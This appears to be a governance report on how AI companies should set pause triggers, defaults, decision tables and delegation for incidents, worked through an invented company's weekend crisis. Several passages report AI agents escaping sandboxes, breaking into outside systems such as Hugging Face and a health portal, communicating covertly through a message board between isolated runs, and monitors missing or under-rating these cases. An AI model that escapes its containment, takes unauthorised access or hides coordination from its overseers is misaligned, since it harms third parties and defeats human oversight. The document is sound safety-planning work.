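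Frazier and Yu treat both kinds of error as equally bad, so their limits meet at 50%. With the invented company's losses, the limits would meet at the expected-loss threshold of 0.25%. If the agents were still running at 05:30, the head of safety should order a stop at any probability above 0.25%, even if the evidence were far below Wald's upper limit.

The same reasoning does not justify lowering the standard for Tuesday's release. Missing the launch date would do far less harm than releasing a dangerous model. Frazier and Yu point out that when missing a deadline is less harmful than guessing, the range in which further investigation is worthwhile may widen as the deadline approaches. The launch manager may feel the same pressure on Monday night as the head of safety felt at 05:30, but should respond by postponing the launch.

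A deadline on its own gives investigators no reason to finish early. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) analyses tests in which detecting an effect is worth the same at any time up to a fixed deadline. For one standard problem, estimating the average of normally distributed data, the best such test never yields a detection before the deadline. A company that wants an earlier answer has to include a penalty for each hour, as the calculation at the start of this section does.

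Laboratory experiments consistently find that people under time pressure answer faster and make more mistakes. Frazier and Yu cite evidence that people and animals gather information nearly optimally in simple perceptual tasks without a deadline. It is less clear whether they correctly lower their standard of evidence as time passes. Hawkins, Forstmann and colleagues (2015), in *Revisiting the Evidence for Collapsing Boundaries and Urgency Signals in Perceptual Decision-Making*, reanalysed data from humans and other primates and found more support overall for a fixed standard than for a falling one, though the amount of practice seemed to matter. These tasks involve quick judgements about simple images, so they are a weak guide to how a team investigates for hours. Still, the findings give the company a reason to write down when its standard changes and to practise the change in drills, since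 staff may not make it unprompted.

### Three practical rules

People under pressure rarely calculate likelihood ratios, and many organisations use simpler rules.

One approach is to act on about 70% of the relevant information. Jeff Bezos recommended this in his 2016 letter to Amazon's shareholders, arguing that waiting for 90% usually means being too slow. He was drawing on business experience and gave no data for the figure. The advice can help perfectionists, but nobody can measure what share of the relevant information they have, and the missing 30% may include a fact that would change the decision. People can also easily confuse having 70% of the information with being 70% confident. An engineer who waited until the danger was 70% likely would be using a threshold 280 times too high, and a manager who released a model that was 70% likely to be safe would be accepting a 30% chance that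 it was unsafe.

US Army doctrine tells commanders to spend no more than one-third of the available time on their own planning and to leave the rest to their subordinates. The Army presents this as a guide and the exact fraction is a convention, but the reasoning is sound because leaders easily forget that other people need time to prepare too. If the invented company learned at 06:00 on Saturday that its release at 06:00 on Tuesday was in doubt, its executives would have until 06:00 on Sunday to choose a plan. If two more layers of management each took a third of the time that remained, the people doing the work would still get about 21 of the 72 hours. For the shutdown itself, the company should use its measured times for relay and action instead of a fraction.

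Splitting a decision into a quick reversible step and a slower final one has the best theoretical support of the three, because it follows from the value of information. In the example above, checking for an hour with the agents running would add about $1 million in expected harm. Checking for an hour during a pause costs $125,000 in lost work, so the pause provides the same information at about an eighth of the cost. Bezos makes a similar distinction in the same letter, where he recommends a lighter process for reversible decisions.

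The quick step must not destroy the evidence needed for the slower one, so the shutdown procedure should preserve the agents' logs and memory. If it wipes them, the company can learn very little during the pause.

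## Choose what happens if nobody decides

A deadline can pass without a decision because the people responsible are asleep, disagree or don't want to commit themselves. Every procedure has a default outcome, written down or not, which is what happens automatically if nobody decides by the deadline. Agents, for example, stay running or paused until somebody intervenes. In the invented incident, the unwritten default would leave the agents running past 05:30. It would also release the model if the company had scheduled Tuesday's launch in software.

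### Who gains from delay

The default affects the outcome even when people reach a decision, because it determines who can wait without losing much. The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed this in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). In their model, an official who wants high spending proposes a budget, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fixed fallback level.

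Suppose the deciding voter wants to spend $100 million and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If the fallback is $90 million, the voter will accept anything up to $110 million. If the fallback is $60 million, the voter will accept up to $140 million. The worse the fallback is for the voter, the more extreme a proposal the official can get passed.

The invented company faces the same problem when deciding how much testing to require before a restart. If the agents restart automatically on Monday, the launch manager can reject every condition and wait. The head of safety would have to settle for weak tests, since any test is better than none. If the agents stay off, the launch manager has to offer tests the head of safety will accept. Real meetings involve more than one take-it-or-leave-it offer, but the side that prefers the default still has less reason to compromise.

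In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argue that a default the better-informed side dislikes can push that side to reveal what it knows in order to escape the default. The team running an AI system usually knows most about it and wants to continue. If the system stays off until the team explains the alert, the team has a reason to investigate quickly and share the results.

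### Four possible defaults

| Default | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Stopping would do serious harm, or the warning is weak | Whoever wants to continue can simply stall |
| Stop | The harm could be irreversible and a pause is cheap | Users lose the system, often because of a false alarm |
| Continue with restrictions | People depend on the system, and staff can remove the dangerous part | It fails if staff have misjudged where the danger lies |
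| Pass to another decider | There is time left, and the next person can act | The next person may not decide either |

Passing the decision to the next person on the list is only a temporary default. The last person may not answer either, so the procedure also needs one of the other three defaults.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August 2026, OpenAI made pausing the default response to serious alerts. Its monitoring system checks a model's internal activity at every token and sends suspicious cases to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can prove within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

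The monitoring covers all use of Astra with tools, including reinforcement learning and evaluations. OpenAI estimates that it takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. That figure does not include work lost to false alarms.

The 30 minutes begin with the alert, which OpenAI aims to issue within 30 minutes of its monitoring picking up a concern. An hour could therefore pass before anyone has to pause anything.

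The September incident is the best-documented test of the rule. DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi* reports that the alert came at 10:02 and the run continued until 12:34. Under the rule, staff should have paused it by 10:32. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the staff's confusion about whether to end the run to the failure of the automatic stop. An automatic stop can make people less ready to act, because if it doesn't fire, they may think no stop is needed. The rule must therefore also name someone to stop the system by hand if the automatic stop fails.

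A rule like this also depends on the alert having the right priority. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI found other cases of agents reaching outside services by the same route, and that the monitoring system had not flagged all of them at the expected severity. In some cases, an agent's failure to get information was treated as evidence that it had not got out, even though its requests had reached outside services. A reviewer who makes the same mistake could cancel a real alert, and if an alert's priority is set too low, the 30-minute clock never starts.

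### Waiting periods before AI helps to build AI

Companies also need a default for when a new model may start helping to build its successor. Without one, staff can use the model this way as soon as it works. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic said on 30 November it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future models. This is a restricted default because the wait covers only that use. The company may lengthen the wait over time.

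Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could increase substantially. The wait would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities". Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* quotes him comparing it to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the chain reaction.

Lifland projects how much each wait would delay two milestones, if companies kept to it throughout the period of rapid AI progress he expects:

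| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are medians. Those for the longer wait are based on the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A company might avoid a wait limited to "significantly greater capabilities" by dividing one large improvement into several small ones.

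A wait also gives staff time to discover problems before the model influences its successor. OpenAI's incidents give a rough idea of how long discovery can take. In July, 11 days passed between the agents regaining internet access and the alert that exposed them. In a slower case described by Mediafax, an agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian health-services portal on 18 June, and OpenAI identified it on 11 August, 54 days later. A 14-day wait would have allowed time for only the first discovery, and a 60-day wait for both. Two incidents can't settle the right length, and OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring. But they are a reason to base the length on how long problems take to surface, and to extend the wait if the tests are unfinished.

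### Defaults in other fields

Unlike Anthropic's wait, the wait before a US drug trial gives an outside regulator time to object. A company may start testing a new drug in people 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives its application, unless the agency puts the trial on hold. The agency therefore cannot block a trial just by being slow. If it misses a problem, the harm is limited to a small group of volunteers under medical supervision.

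The United States once had a similar default for selling drugs. Under a 1938 law, an application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA acted. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the clock. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries. In 1962 Congress required the FDA's explicit approval before a company could sell a new drug. Drug trials and drug sales now have opposite defaults, which makes sense because a mistake about a sale could hurt many more people.

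During the Cold War, American bomber crews could take off on warning of a Soviet attack and fly to a set point, but by default they had to turn back unless they received a confirmed order to continue. A bomber with a broken radio would therefore return home instead of starting a war. But a real attack on the communications system might have prevented retaliation.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) changed its default to stop countries from blocking rulings against them. Before 1995, every member had to accept a ruling, including the loser. Since then, the WTO has adopted a ruling unless every member objects, including the winner. But an appeal delays adoption. The United States blocked appointments to the appeals body, which by December 2019 had too few judges to hear new cases. Losing countries could then stall a ruling by filing an appeal that nobody could hear. A company would create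 the same loophole if it suspended a deadline until a committee replied but set no date for the reply.

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically after a large fall. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that exchanges set the level that triggers a halt in advance, while everyone is calm. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index halts trading for 15 minutes, as does a 13% fall, except late in the day. A 20% fall closes the market for the day. The 7% rule halted trading on four days in March 2020, and trading resumed each time.

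China's stock market circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From 4 January 2016, a 5% fall in the CSI 300 index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. Both happened on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the scheme that evening. Because the two limits were so close, investors had a reason to sell quickly after the first halt, before the second ended trading for the day. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) shows in a mathematical model how a halt can make prices more volatile as they approach the limit. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a falling currency, so the circuit breaker was probably not the only cause of the selling.

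Staff at an AI company might similarly rush to finish experiments or copy results out of the system if they knew that an automatic stop was half an hour away. It would help to block new outside connections and large transfers as soon as the alert fires, before anyone decides about the full stop.

### Grenfell Tower and the outdated default

A default that has been right for years can become dangerous within minutes. In the early hours of 14 June 2017, a kitchen fire on the fourth floor of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in London, spread to the building's outer cladding. The fire service's standard advice was that people whose own flats were not affected should "stay put". This makes sense if walls, floors and fire doors keep a fire inside the flat where it starts, but at Grenfell the cladding carried the fire to the roof within little more than half an hour of the first emergency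 call. The incident commander did not withdraw the advice until 02:47, and 72 people died in the fire.

The public inquiry's *Phase 1 Report* (2019) concluded that commanders could and should have decided to evacuate between 01:30 and 01:50, and that this would probably have saved lives. The commanders had not been trained to recognise when an evacuation was necessary, and "stay put" was so firmly established that abandoning it was almost unthinkable. Evacuation would also have been dangerous, because the tower had one narrow staircase, which was filling with smoke, and there was no plan for getting everyone out.

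The remedy is to write down the assumption behind a default, the observation that would disprove it, and who must act on that observation. For "stay put", the observation would be fire spreading beyond the flat where it started. OpenAI had at least written down the assumptions behind its September run. According to Business Standard, the safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The alert at 10:02 was evidence against the first assumption. If permission to continue had depended on that assumption, staff would have known they had to stop the run, however harmless the agent's questions looked.

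### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is a poor default if people depend on the system for something urgent. The Fable 5 shutdown, for example, cut off users in hospitals. A company's security team may also need a model to find the weakness that attackers are using. A restricted mode can keep the essential service going while removing whatever makes the system dangerous.

In the invented incident, with a 1% probability of danger, the expected loss is $20 million if the agents keep running and about $5 million if they are stopped until Monday. A restricted mode that cost only $1 million in lost work would still have to prevent about 80% of the possible harm to be better than a full stop.

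Now suppose hospitals already relied on the agents, so that a false stop caused another $50 million of harm. A full stop would then have an expected loss of about $54 million, which is worse than letting the agents run. A restricted mode that prevented only half the harm would have an expected loss of about $11 million and would be the best of the three.

The company can restrict what the model does (for example, by removing its tools and internet access), restrict who uses it, or switch users to an older model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a version of the first approach. As with OpenAI's internal monitor, a user of ChatGPT or Codex, its coding product, may be able to review a paused task and continue it, but a task that came through the interface for other companies' software stops. OpenAI warns that these checks may interrupt legitimate work, including cyber-defence. It planned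 to give access for advanced security work to a small group of testers first, and then to more defenders.

A restricted mode works only if staff know which part of the system is dangerous and the agents can't undo the restriction. Staff also have to build and test the mode before an emergency. In a hospital, that includes checking that the older model works with the hospital's software.

### How a stop ends

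A pause can end on a set date, when someone meets a condition, or when nobody renews it. OpenAI said its September pause would last until staff had confirmed that the gap was closed and done more adversarial testing (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI agents escaped a secure ‘sandbox’ again last weekend*). The company then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown weaknesses, which OpenAI fixed before ending the pause after 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

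OpenAI judged for itself whether it had met the condition, and competition gave it a reason to judge leniently. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI complained that the pause came at a "real competitive cost" while it did not know whether its rivals followed similar standards. Outside checks were incomplete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several other weaknesses in a separate review. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but in late October they said they had not verified the fixes.

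Anthropic has set an end date for its delay to pretraining, but says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. People who want more time will therefore have to make their case then. An end date keeps a pause from continuing through neglect, but it also means the pause can end simply because nobody met to consider extending it.

Whether a stop should lapse or continue if nobody decides depends on who ordered it. A government's emergency order should lapse unless officials defend it, because otherwise they could keep a company closed by doing nothing. A company's own pause after a serious alert should continue until someone shows that a restart is safe. The launch team loses money every day the system is off, so it will probably press for a decision.

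That puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restart. But each renewal of the pause should last for a fixed time and require a new justification from whoever requests it, so that a pause that no longer has a purpose is reviewed.

### A default clause for the invented company

The invented company could adopt this clause:

| Deadline | What happens if nobody has decided |
|---|---|
| Saturday 03:00 | The agents stop automatically, and the government contact receives a prepared warning. An older model takes over any security work |
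| Saturday 03:40 | If any agent is still running, the second on-call engineer shuts it down by hand without asking permission |
| Four hours after the stop | The agents stay off until Monday at 09:00 |
| Monday 09:00 | The agents stay off for up to a week, and the chief executive must decide about the restart |
| Monday 18:00 | The company postpones Tuesday's release |
| The following Monday 09:00 | The agents stay off, and the decision passes to the board, which must meet within two days |

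The first deadline comes half an hour after the news reaches the head of safety. The head of safety, or the deputy in charge, can cancel the automatic stop by recording a specific explanation for the alert, such as proof that the outside server belongs to the company, but the launch manager cannot cancel it. With a stop at 03:00, the agents should be off by 03:40. If they are not, staff have almost two more hours in which a manual shutdown can still work. Waiting until 05:30 would give people longer to investigate but leave no time to recover if the automatic stop failed.

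The engineer's authority to pause the agents expires after four hours, but the agents stay paused. If they restarted automatically, they would come back online on a night when nobody answered the phone. The chief executive decides whether to restart them, or the board does if the chief executive makes no decision.

The 03:40 check should look at the agents themselves. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, warns that successfully registering a safety block does not confirm that work has stopped or that earlier actions have been reversed. The company can test the whole clause in a drill by sending an alert, telling everyone not to respond, and checking at each deadline whether the right thing happens.

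## Write down decision points, information needs and branch plans

The default clause takes effect when nobody decides. It is better for the decision owner to decide, which requires having the right facts before the deadline. Military staffs prepare for this by listing the decisions a commander will probably face, the facts each decision depends on, and the people who must report those facts.

### How military planners link facts to decisions

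The US armed forces describe the method in the Army manual *Planning and Orders Production* (FM 5-0, 2022) and in Joint Publication 5-0, which covers operations involving several services. Planners begin with a decision point, a moment or event foreseen in a plan at which a leader must choose between prepared courses of action. Byerly points out in *Flattening the Decision Cycle in Tactical Units* that a decision point shows when a decision is due but leaves the choice to the commander.

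Planners then ask what the commander needs to know. A critical information requirement is a fact that staff must report at once because the commander has said in advance that a decision depends on it. It may concern the enemy, the surroundings or the commander's own forces. According to a passage of FM 5-0 quoted in the U.S. Army's *Critical Information for Informed Decision Making*, a requirement applies only to the commander who set it and only in a specific operation. An AI company therefore can't simply copy another company's list.

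Bolton and Prescott (2024), in *Commander’s Critical Information Requirements*, recommend planning backwards from the decision. For Tuesday's release in the invented incident, that would work as follows:

1. **Name the decision and its latest time.** The chief executive must decide by 18:00 on Monday whether to release the model.
2. **List the facts that could change the choice.** The main one is whether staff have found and fixed the cause of the outside connection.
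3. **Choose indicators, the observable signs that answer the question.** Here they are a log entry showing how the agents got out and a deliberate repeat of the escape that fails.
4. **Assign a source and a reporting time.** A team with no stake in the launch repeats the escape. The chief executive needs two hours to read and question the result, so the team must report by 16:00. If the test takes 30 hours, it has to start by 10:00 on Sunday.
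5. **Prepare the branch plan.** If the cause is still unknown, the company postpones the release and sends customers a notice it has already drafted.

Intelligence staff call the 16:00 deadline the "latest time information is of value". If the team doesn't work out this deadline, it might start the test on Monday morning and finish on Tuesday afternoon, after the release.

Bolton and Prescott suggest writing the result as a sentence with three parts. *If* the team has fixed the cause, *and* enough staff are on duty to monitor the released model, *then* the chief executive decides whether to release it. The middle part covers the company's readiness, which is easy to forget. An emergency stop should have no middle part, because the engineer can't wait until everything is ready.

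Joint Staff J7's *Commander's Critical Information Requirements (CCIRs)* (2020), a paper by military trainers who observe US headquarters, adds that a headquarters should specify whether staff must report by phone or email, whom they must reach, and how soon. It also recommends a separate list of "wake-up criteria", events the commander wants to hear about immediately even if they may not require a decision. At an AI company, that list might include a journalist's call about an outage. Neither paper measures whether headquarters that follow this advice make better decisions.

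### Branches and sequels

A branch plan is an alternative prepared in case events depart from the main plan in a foreseen way. A sequel is a plan for what comes after the current operation, depending on how it ends. Joint Staff J7 gives redistributing forces as an example of a branch decision and withdrawing them as an example of a sequel decision.

In the invented incident, the main plan is to stop the agents before they can copy the model's weights. If the logs show that the weights have already left, stopping the agents won't prevent the theft, and the company needs a branch plan for blocking further transfers and getting the outside server disconnected.

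The sequels begin once the agents are off, and the company can prepare three:

- If the connection turns out to be harmless, the chief executive restarts the agents and the release stays on schedule.
- If staff find and fix a fault, the agents restart after the repeat test, but the release waits for a new safety case.
- If nobody can explain the connection, the agents stay off and the company brings in outside investigators.

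Staff may need the branch plan within minutes, so they should draft its orders beforehand. Bolton and Prescott recommend this for military contingency plans, because staff can then finish and issue the orders as soon as the commander decides. The sequels can usually wait until morning, and they depend on a broader judgement than a single reading from a monitoring system can support.

### A decision table for the invented incident

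The company could put the whole plan for the weekend in one table:

| Decision | Trigger | Source | Who is told | Deadline | Options | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Agents reach an outside server without authorisation | Network monitor | On-call engineer, head of safety and both deputies, by phone at the same time | Saturday 05:30 | Stop all agents, or record a specific explanation and continue | Agents stop automatically at 03:00 |
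| Warn | The engineer orders a stop | On-call engineer | Government contact | Saturday 03:40 | Warn the government alone, or the server's owner as well | The prepared warning goes to the government at 03:00 |
| Contain | A large outgoing transfer, or another sign that the weights have left | Network and storage logs | Heads of safety and security, government contact | 30 minutes after the sign appears | Block all outgoing traffic, ask the server's host to disconnect it, or both | On-call engineer blocks all outgoing traffic |
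| Extend | Nobody can explain the connection, or two of five reviewers see a danger | Security and safety staff | Head of safety | Four hours after the stop | Keep the agents off, or refer an early restart to the chief executive | Agents stay off until Monday 09:00 |
| Restart | The cause is fixed and the repeat test fails to produce an escape | Team with no stake in the launch | Safety committee and chief executive | The following Monday, 09:00 | Restart fully, restart with restrictions, or stay off | Agents stay off and the board decides |
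| Release | The report on the cause arrives, due Monday 16:00 | The same team, plus outside evaluators | Chief executive and launch manager | Monday 18:00 | Release, release to a few customers, or postpone | The company postpones |

"Contain" is the branch, and "Restart" and "Release" belong to the sequels. At 02:10 the head of safety needs only the first three of the six rows. The other three can stay hidden until the agents are off.

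The table leaves out reports that would slow people down. Joint Staff J7 warns that subordinates act more slowly when senior commanders keep demanding information about decisions they have already delegated. The on-call engineer may stop the agents without approval, so the chief executive should not expect a briefing beforehand.

### The warning signs at OpenAI, May to July 2026

OpenAI engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May, weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. This account comes from Rosenbacke and colleagues' summary of a brief on the incident, which a scientific panel established by the UN General Assembly published in September.

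OpenAI says the leaders who handled the related incident on 5 July did not know about the message board that one team had seen in late May. The company discovered the break-in only after the alert on 19 July.

A written requirement might have brought the signal to a decision owner. Here are four that OpenAI could have had:

| Staff must report | When the report would have been due | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
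| Confirmed harm to an outside organisation | After 19 July | The harm has already happened |
| Any agent that reaches the internet from a closed environment | Late May | Staff may treat it as a network fault |
| Any communication between runs meant to stay separate | Late May | Staff have to recognise it as communication |
| Forbidden behaviour that returns after a fix | Days after evaluations restarted | The first fix has already failed |

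The second is the best choice because the engineers had already seen the traffic and could have reported it without knowing what the agents were trying to do. The requirement should specify the recipient (such as the head of safety), the time limit (such as one hour), and the decision needed (whether the evaluations may continue before staff have closed the route).

Without that last question, somebody might have logged the report as a fault and repaired it, which probably would not have been enough. According to the panel's brief, OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped the message board, but a new board appeared within days once evaluations restarted. A problem that comes back after a fix is evidence that staff have misunderstood it, so the fourth requirement is a useful backup.

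The right requirement is easier to choose in hindsight. In May, this one would also have produced reports about misconfigured tests and other harmless traffic, and a head of safety receiving dozens a week could have overlooked the important one. The requirement would have given OpenAI about six weeks to notice the problem before the break-in, but someone would still have had to read the reports together.

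Staff also have to look for the sign they are supposed to report. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that, after OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. A rule requiring staff to report such access would have led to very few calls, and none before the search. Bolton and Prescott describe a similar problem in military headquarters, which often leave their information requirements out of their plans for collecting intelligence.

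### CRITIC and the speed of reporting

In 1957, warnings were reaching the top of the US government too slowly. Tidwell's *Notes on the Critic System*, a declassified article released by the CIA, describes a study of reporting on a crisis between Turkey and Syria and on Soviet military activity. Many critically important items had taken more than 24 hours to reach the White House. On average, such a message took nine and a half hours just to get from the person reporting it to intelligence staff in Washington.

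The government responded by creating CRITIC, which began operating on 21 July 1958. Officials listed subjects that might need the president's immediate attention. Anyone in the field with information on one of them marked their message "CRITIC" and sent it by the fastest means available. The mark ensured that all the main intelligence agencies in Washington received the message at the same time.

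The average time soon fell to about an hour and a half, and by the end of the first year it was an hour or less. Tidwell credits the second fall partly to better equipment, so the first is a better guide to what the list and the routing achieved. This before-and-after comparison had no control group, but the drop is too large to dismiss. It shows that messages travelled faster, but it doesn't show whether presidents made better decisions.

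An AI company would recognise the system's early problems. Some reporters wrote too much. One message ran to about 3,000 code groups, which would have taken at least half an hour to send on equipment that handled 60 to 100 words a minute. Another reporter addressed a message personally to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had to get out of bed and authorise its release before it could go to its proper recipients. A company can avoid both problems by asking for only a few facts in the first report and sending it to a fixed list of people.

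Tidwell also describes a misunderstanding that resembles what happened at OpenAI. Some officials thought every CRITIC message should be very important in itself, but many items became important only as part of a pattern. Only people in Washington could see the pattern, so field staff had to send items that might prove trivial. An engineer who sees one odd connection is in the same position, and needs permission to report it without first proving that it matters.

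Hastings-Woodhouse recommends CRITIC as a model for alerts about dangerous AI capabilities in a government project. In the 1979 version she describes, any government official could write a message, but only the National Security Agency could forward it to its final destination. Routing messages through one agency filters out trivial reports but can also delay a real one. An AI company with a three-hour window would be safer alerting the head of safety and the people checking the report at the same time.

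### If-then commitments

The AI industry's closest equivalent to the decision table is the if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky set out the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain capability, and to delay the model if they are not ready. In one of his examples, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to make sure users could not easily get that help. Frontier safety frameworks follow the same pattern.

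The main attraction is that people who disagree about the danger can still agree on the commitment. Someone who thinks models will never reach the capability expects never to have to act on the promise, and someone who thinks they will reach it next year gets the safeguards in time.

An if-then commitment binds a developer to an action in advance, whereas a military decision point leaves the commander free to choose when the time comes. The commitment is harder to abandon under pressure, but it requires the wrong action if its trigger is set off in error. A firm commitment therefore suits a short stop, which is easy to reverse. A decision point is better for a restart or a release, where the facts will need interpretation.

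Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes extending the idea to everyone who has to respond to an incident. A public authority would publish a set of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies might post a bond, which they would forfeit if they failed to act when their own trigger occurred.

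If the authorities in the other country had filed a plan in a registry like this, and noted in it that they needed 90 minutes to disconnect a server, the invented company could have set the 03:40 deadline for its warning long before the incident.

Mengesha also cites experiments based on climate policy, in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a catastrophe. When the players did not know how much was enough, they contributed too little, even though they wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. Published plans would reduce uncertainty about what others will do, but not about where the danger begins.

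Companies may resist because vague plans leave them room to negotiate with regulators and competitors, and because each company would bear the cost of preparations that mostly benefit others. Detailed plans could also help an attacker, so Mengesha would allow the authority to restrict access to them. The registry is still a proposal, and nobody knows whether companies would file honest plans.

### Warning indicators for loss of control

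A trigger can also be a change in how AI systems behave. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a method from intelligence agencies, which watch for agreed signs of an attack. It proposes seven indicators:

- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preservation
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations
- gradual drift away from safe behaviour

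The paper finds evidence that all seven have already occurred, at least in experiments or research. It therefore also grades how serious the evidence is:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, or measurable harm |
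| 5 | Controls have failed, and there are few ways to contain large-scale harm |

The OpenAI incident is hard to place on this scale. It began in internal training and evaluations, which suggests Level 1, but it also compromised another company's systems, and measurable harm belongs to Level 4. In May, staff using the scale would probably have chosen Level 1 and seen little reason to hurry.

The levels may still help governments track the overall risk. A company needs narrower triggers, because the levels don't specify who should act and some of the indicators, such as scheming, depend on a diagnosis.

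### How written plans fail

The most common problem may be that the list is too long. Every team wants its own concern on it, and a leader who receives forty urgent facts has to work out which ones matter. Bolton and Prescott note that Joint Publication 5-0 recommends a short list. They suggest keeping it manageable by putting the next decision and the greatest risk first, dropping requirements that no longer matter, and delegating some decisions. Headquarters often keep long lists that mix critical requirements with things the commander merely wants to know.

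Even a short list is useless if nobody can tell when a trigger has occurred. In September 2025, Hastings-Woodhouse found that Anthropic had not specified which capabilities would put a model at the fourth of its AI Safety Levels, although the company expected to reach that level within two years. xAI had named the tests it would use but not the scores that would require it to act. A company can check a trigger by giving five employees the same description of an incident and asking whether the trigger has occurred. If they disagree, the company should rewrite the trigger.

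Test scores make clear triggers, but models can pass them quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that OpenAI's o1 scored 2% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and its successor o3, released months later, scored 25%. A company with a trigger at 20% would have gone from far below it to past it with one new model. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore recommends setting the capability level that staff must report well below the level that requires a pause. She also recommends reports at regular intervals and whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grows by a set factor. OpenAI's framework at the time required new tests each time effective compute doubled, while Google DeepMind's allowed sixfold growth between tests.

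Once models answer nearly every question correctly, a test can no longer distinguish a capable model from a far more capable one. The test therefore needs its own decision point. For example, when a model scores 70%, the plan could require staff to prepare a harder test before anyone trains the next model.

A company may also change a threshold just as it becomes inconvenient. OpenAI announced the rewrite of its Preparedness Framework in the same month that Astra came close to the framework's highest level for cyber capabilities. The old text was due for revision, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is making an overdue change or avoiding an inconvenient threshold. Mengesha points to a more open form of flexibility at Anthropic, whose policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without them. That condition was public in advance,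 but it could only weaken the commitment.

False alarms make such changes more likely by creating pressure to relax the standard. A company could reduce the temptation by applying a new threshold only to future models and publishing what the old threshold would have required for the current model. Dated filings in Mengesha's registry would make any change visible.

The hardest failure to prevent is a crisis that nobody foresaw. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself to outside computers but can't improve itself, and he finds no explicit trigger for this in existing frameworks. Joint Staff J7 accepts that senior commanders can't predict every decision they will face, but recommends continuing to plan for branches and sequels. Some of that work is useful even in a crisis nobody planned for, because an engineer can still use the telephone list, the draft warning and the measured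 shutdown time.

Plans also go out of date while people are following them. The U.S. Army article that quotes FM 5-0 describes a division whose staff assessed their operation every day but did not deliberately re-examine the plan's assumptions. When leaders asked the staff to revise what they needed to know about their own forces, they struggled at first. The U.S. Army's *Staff Facilitation of Commander Decision Making in LSCO* reports that staffs in several recent exercises often failed to meet commanders' information needs.

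An AI company could have one rule for events its table doesn't cover. If anything contradicts an assumption in the safety case and nobody can explain it within an hour, the on-call engineer phones the head of safety, who decides whether the work may continue.

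## Delegate urgent action through a statement of intent

An on-call engineer may be unable to reach the head of safety, or may not have time to explain the problem. She then has to work out for herself what the company would want. Armies have faced this difficulty since battlefields grew too large for one general to see. Many now use mission command, in which leaders state the purpose and subordinates decide how to achieve it.

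### From Prussia to the US Army

Mission command grew out of Napoleon's defeat of the Prussian army at Jena in 1806. Prussian reformers realized afterward that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of that staff in 1857, thought no plan could be relied on beyond the first clash with the enemy's main force, so he gave his commanders an objective and left the tactics to them. The German army wrote the approach into its regulations in 1888, after Prussia had used it in three wars.

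The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), a manual with the number ADP 6-0, sets out the American version. It has seven principles:

- **Competence:** people have trained enough to do their jobs without detailed instructions.
- **Mutual trust:** subordinates expect their commander to support reasonable decisions, and the commander expects them to make such decisions.
- **Shared understanding:** everyone has a similar picture of the situation and uses the same terms for it.
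- **Commander's intent:** a short statement of the purpose of an operation and the result wanted, meant to guide people who cannot ask for orders.
- **Mission orders:** orders specify the result and leave the method open.
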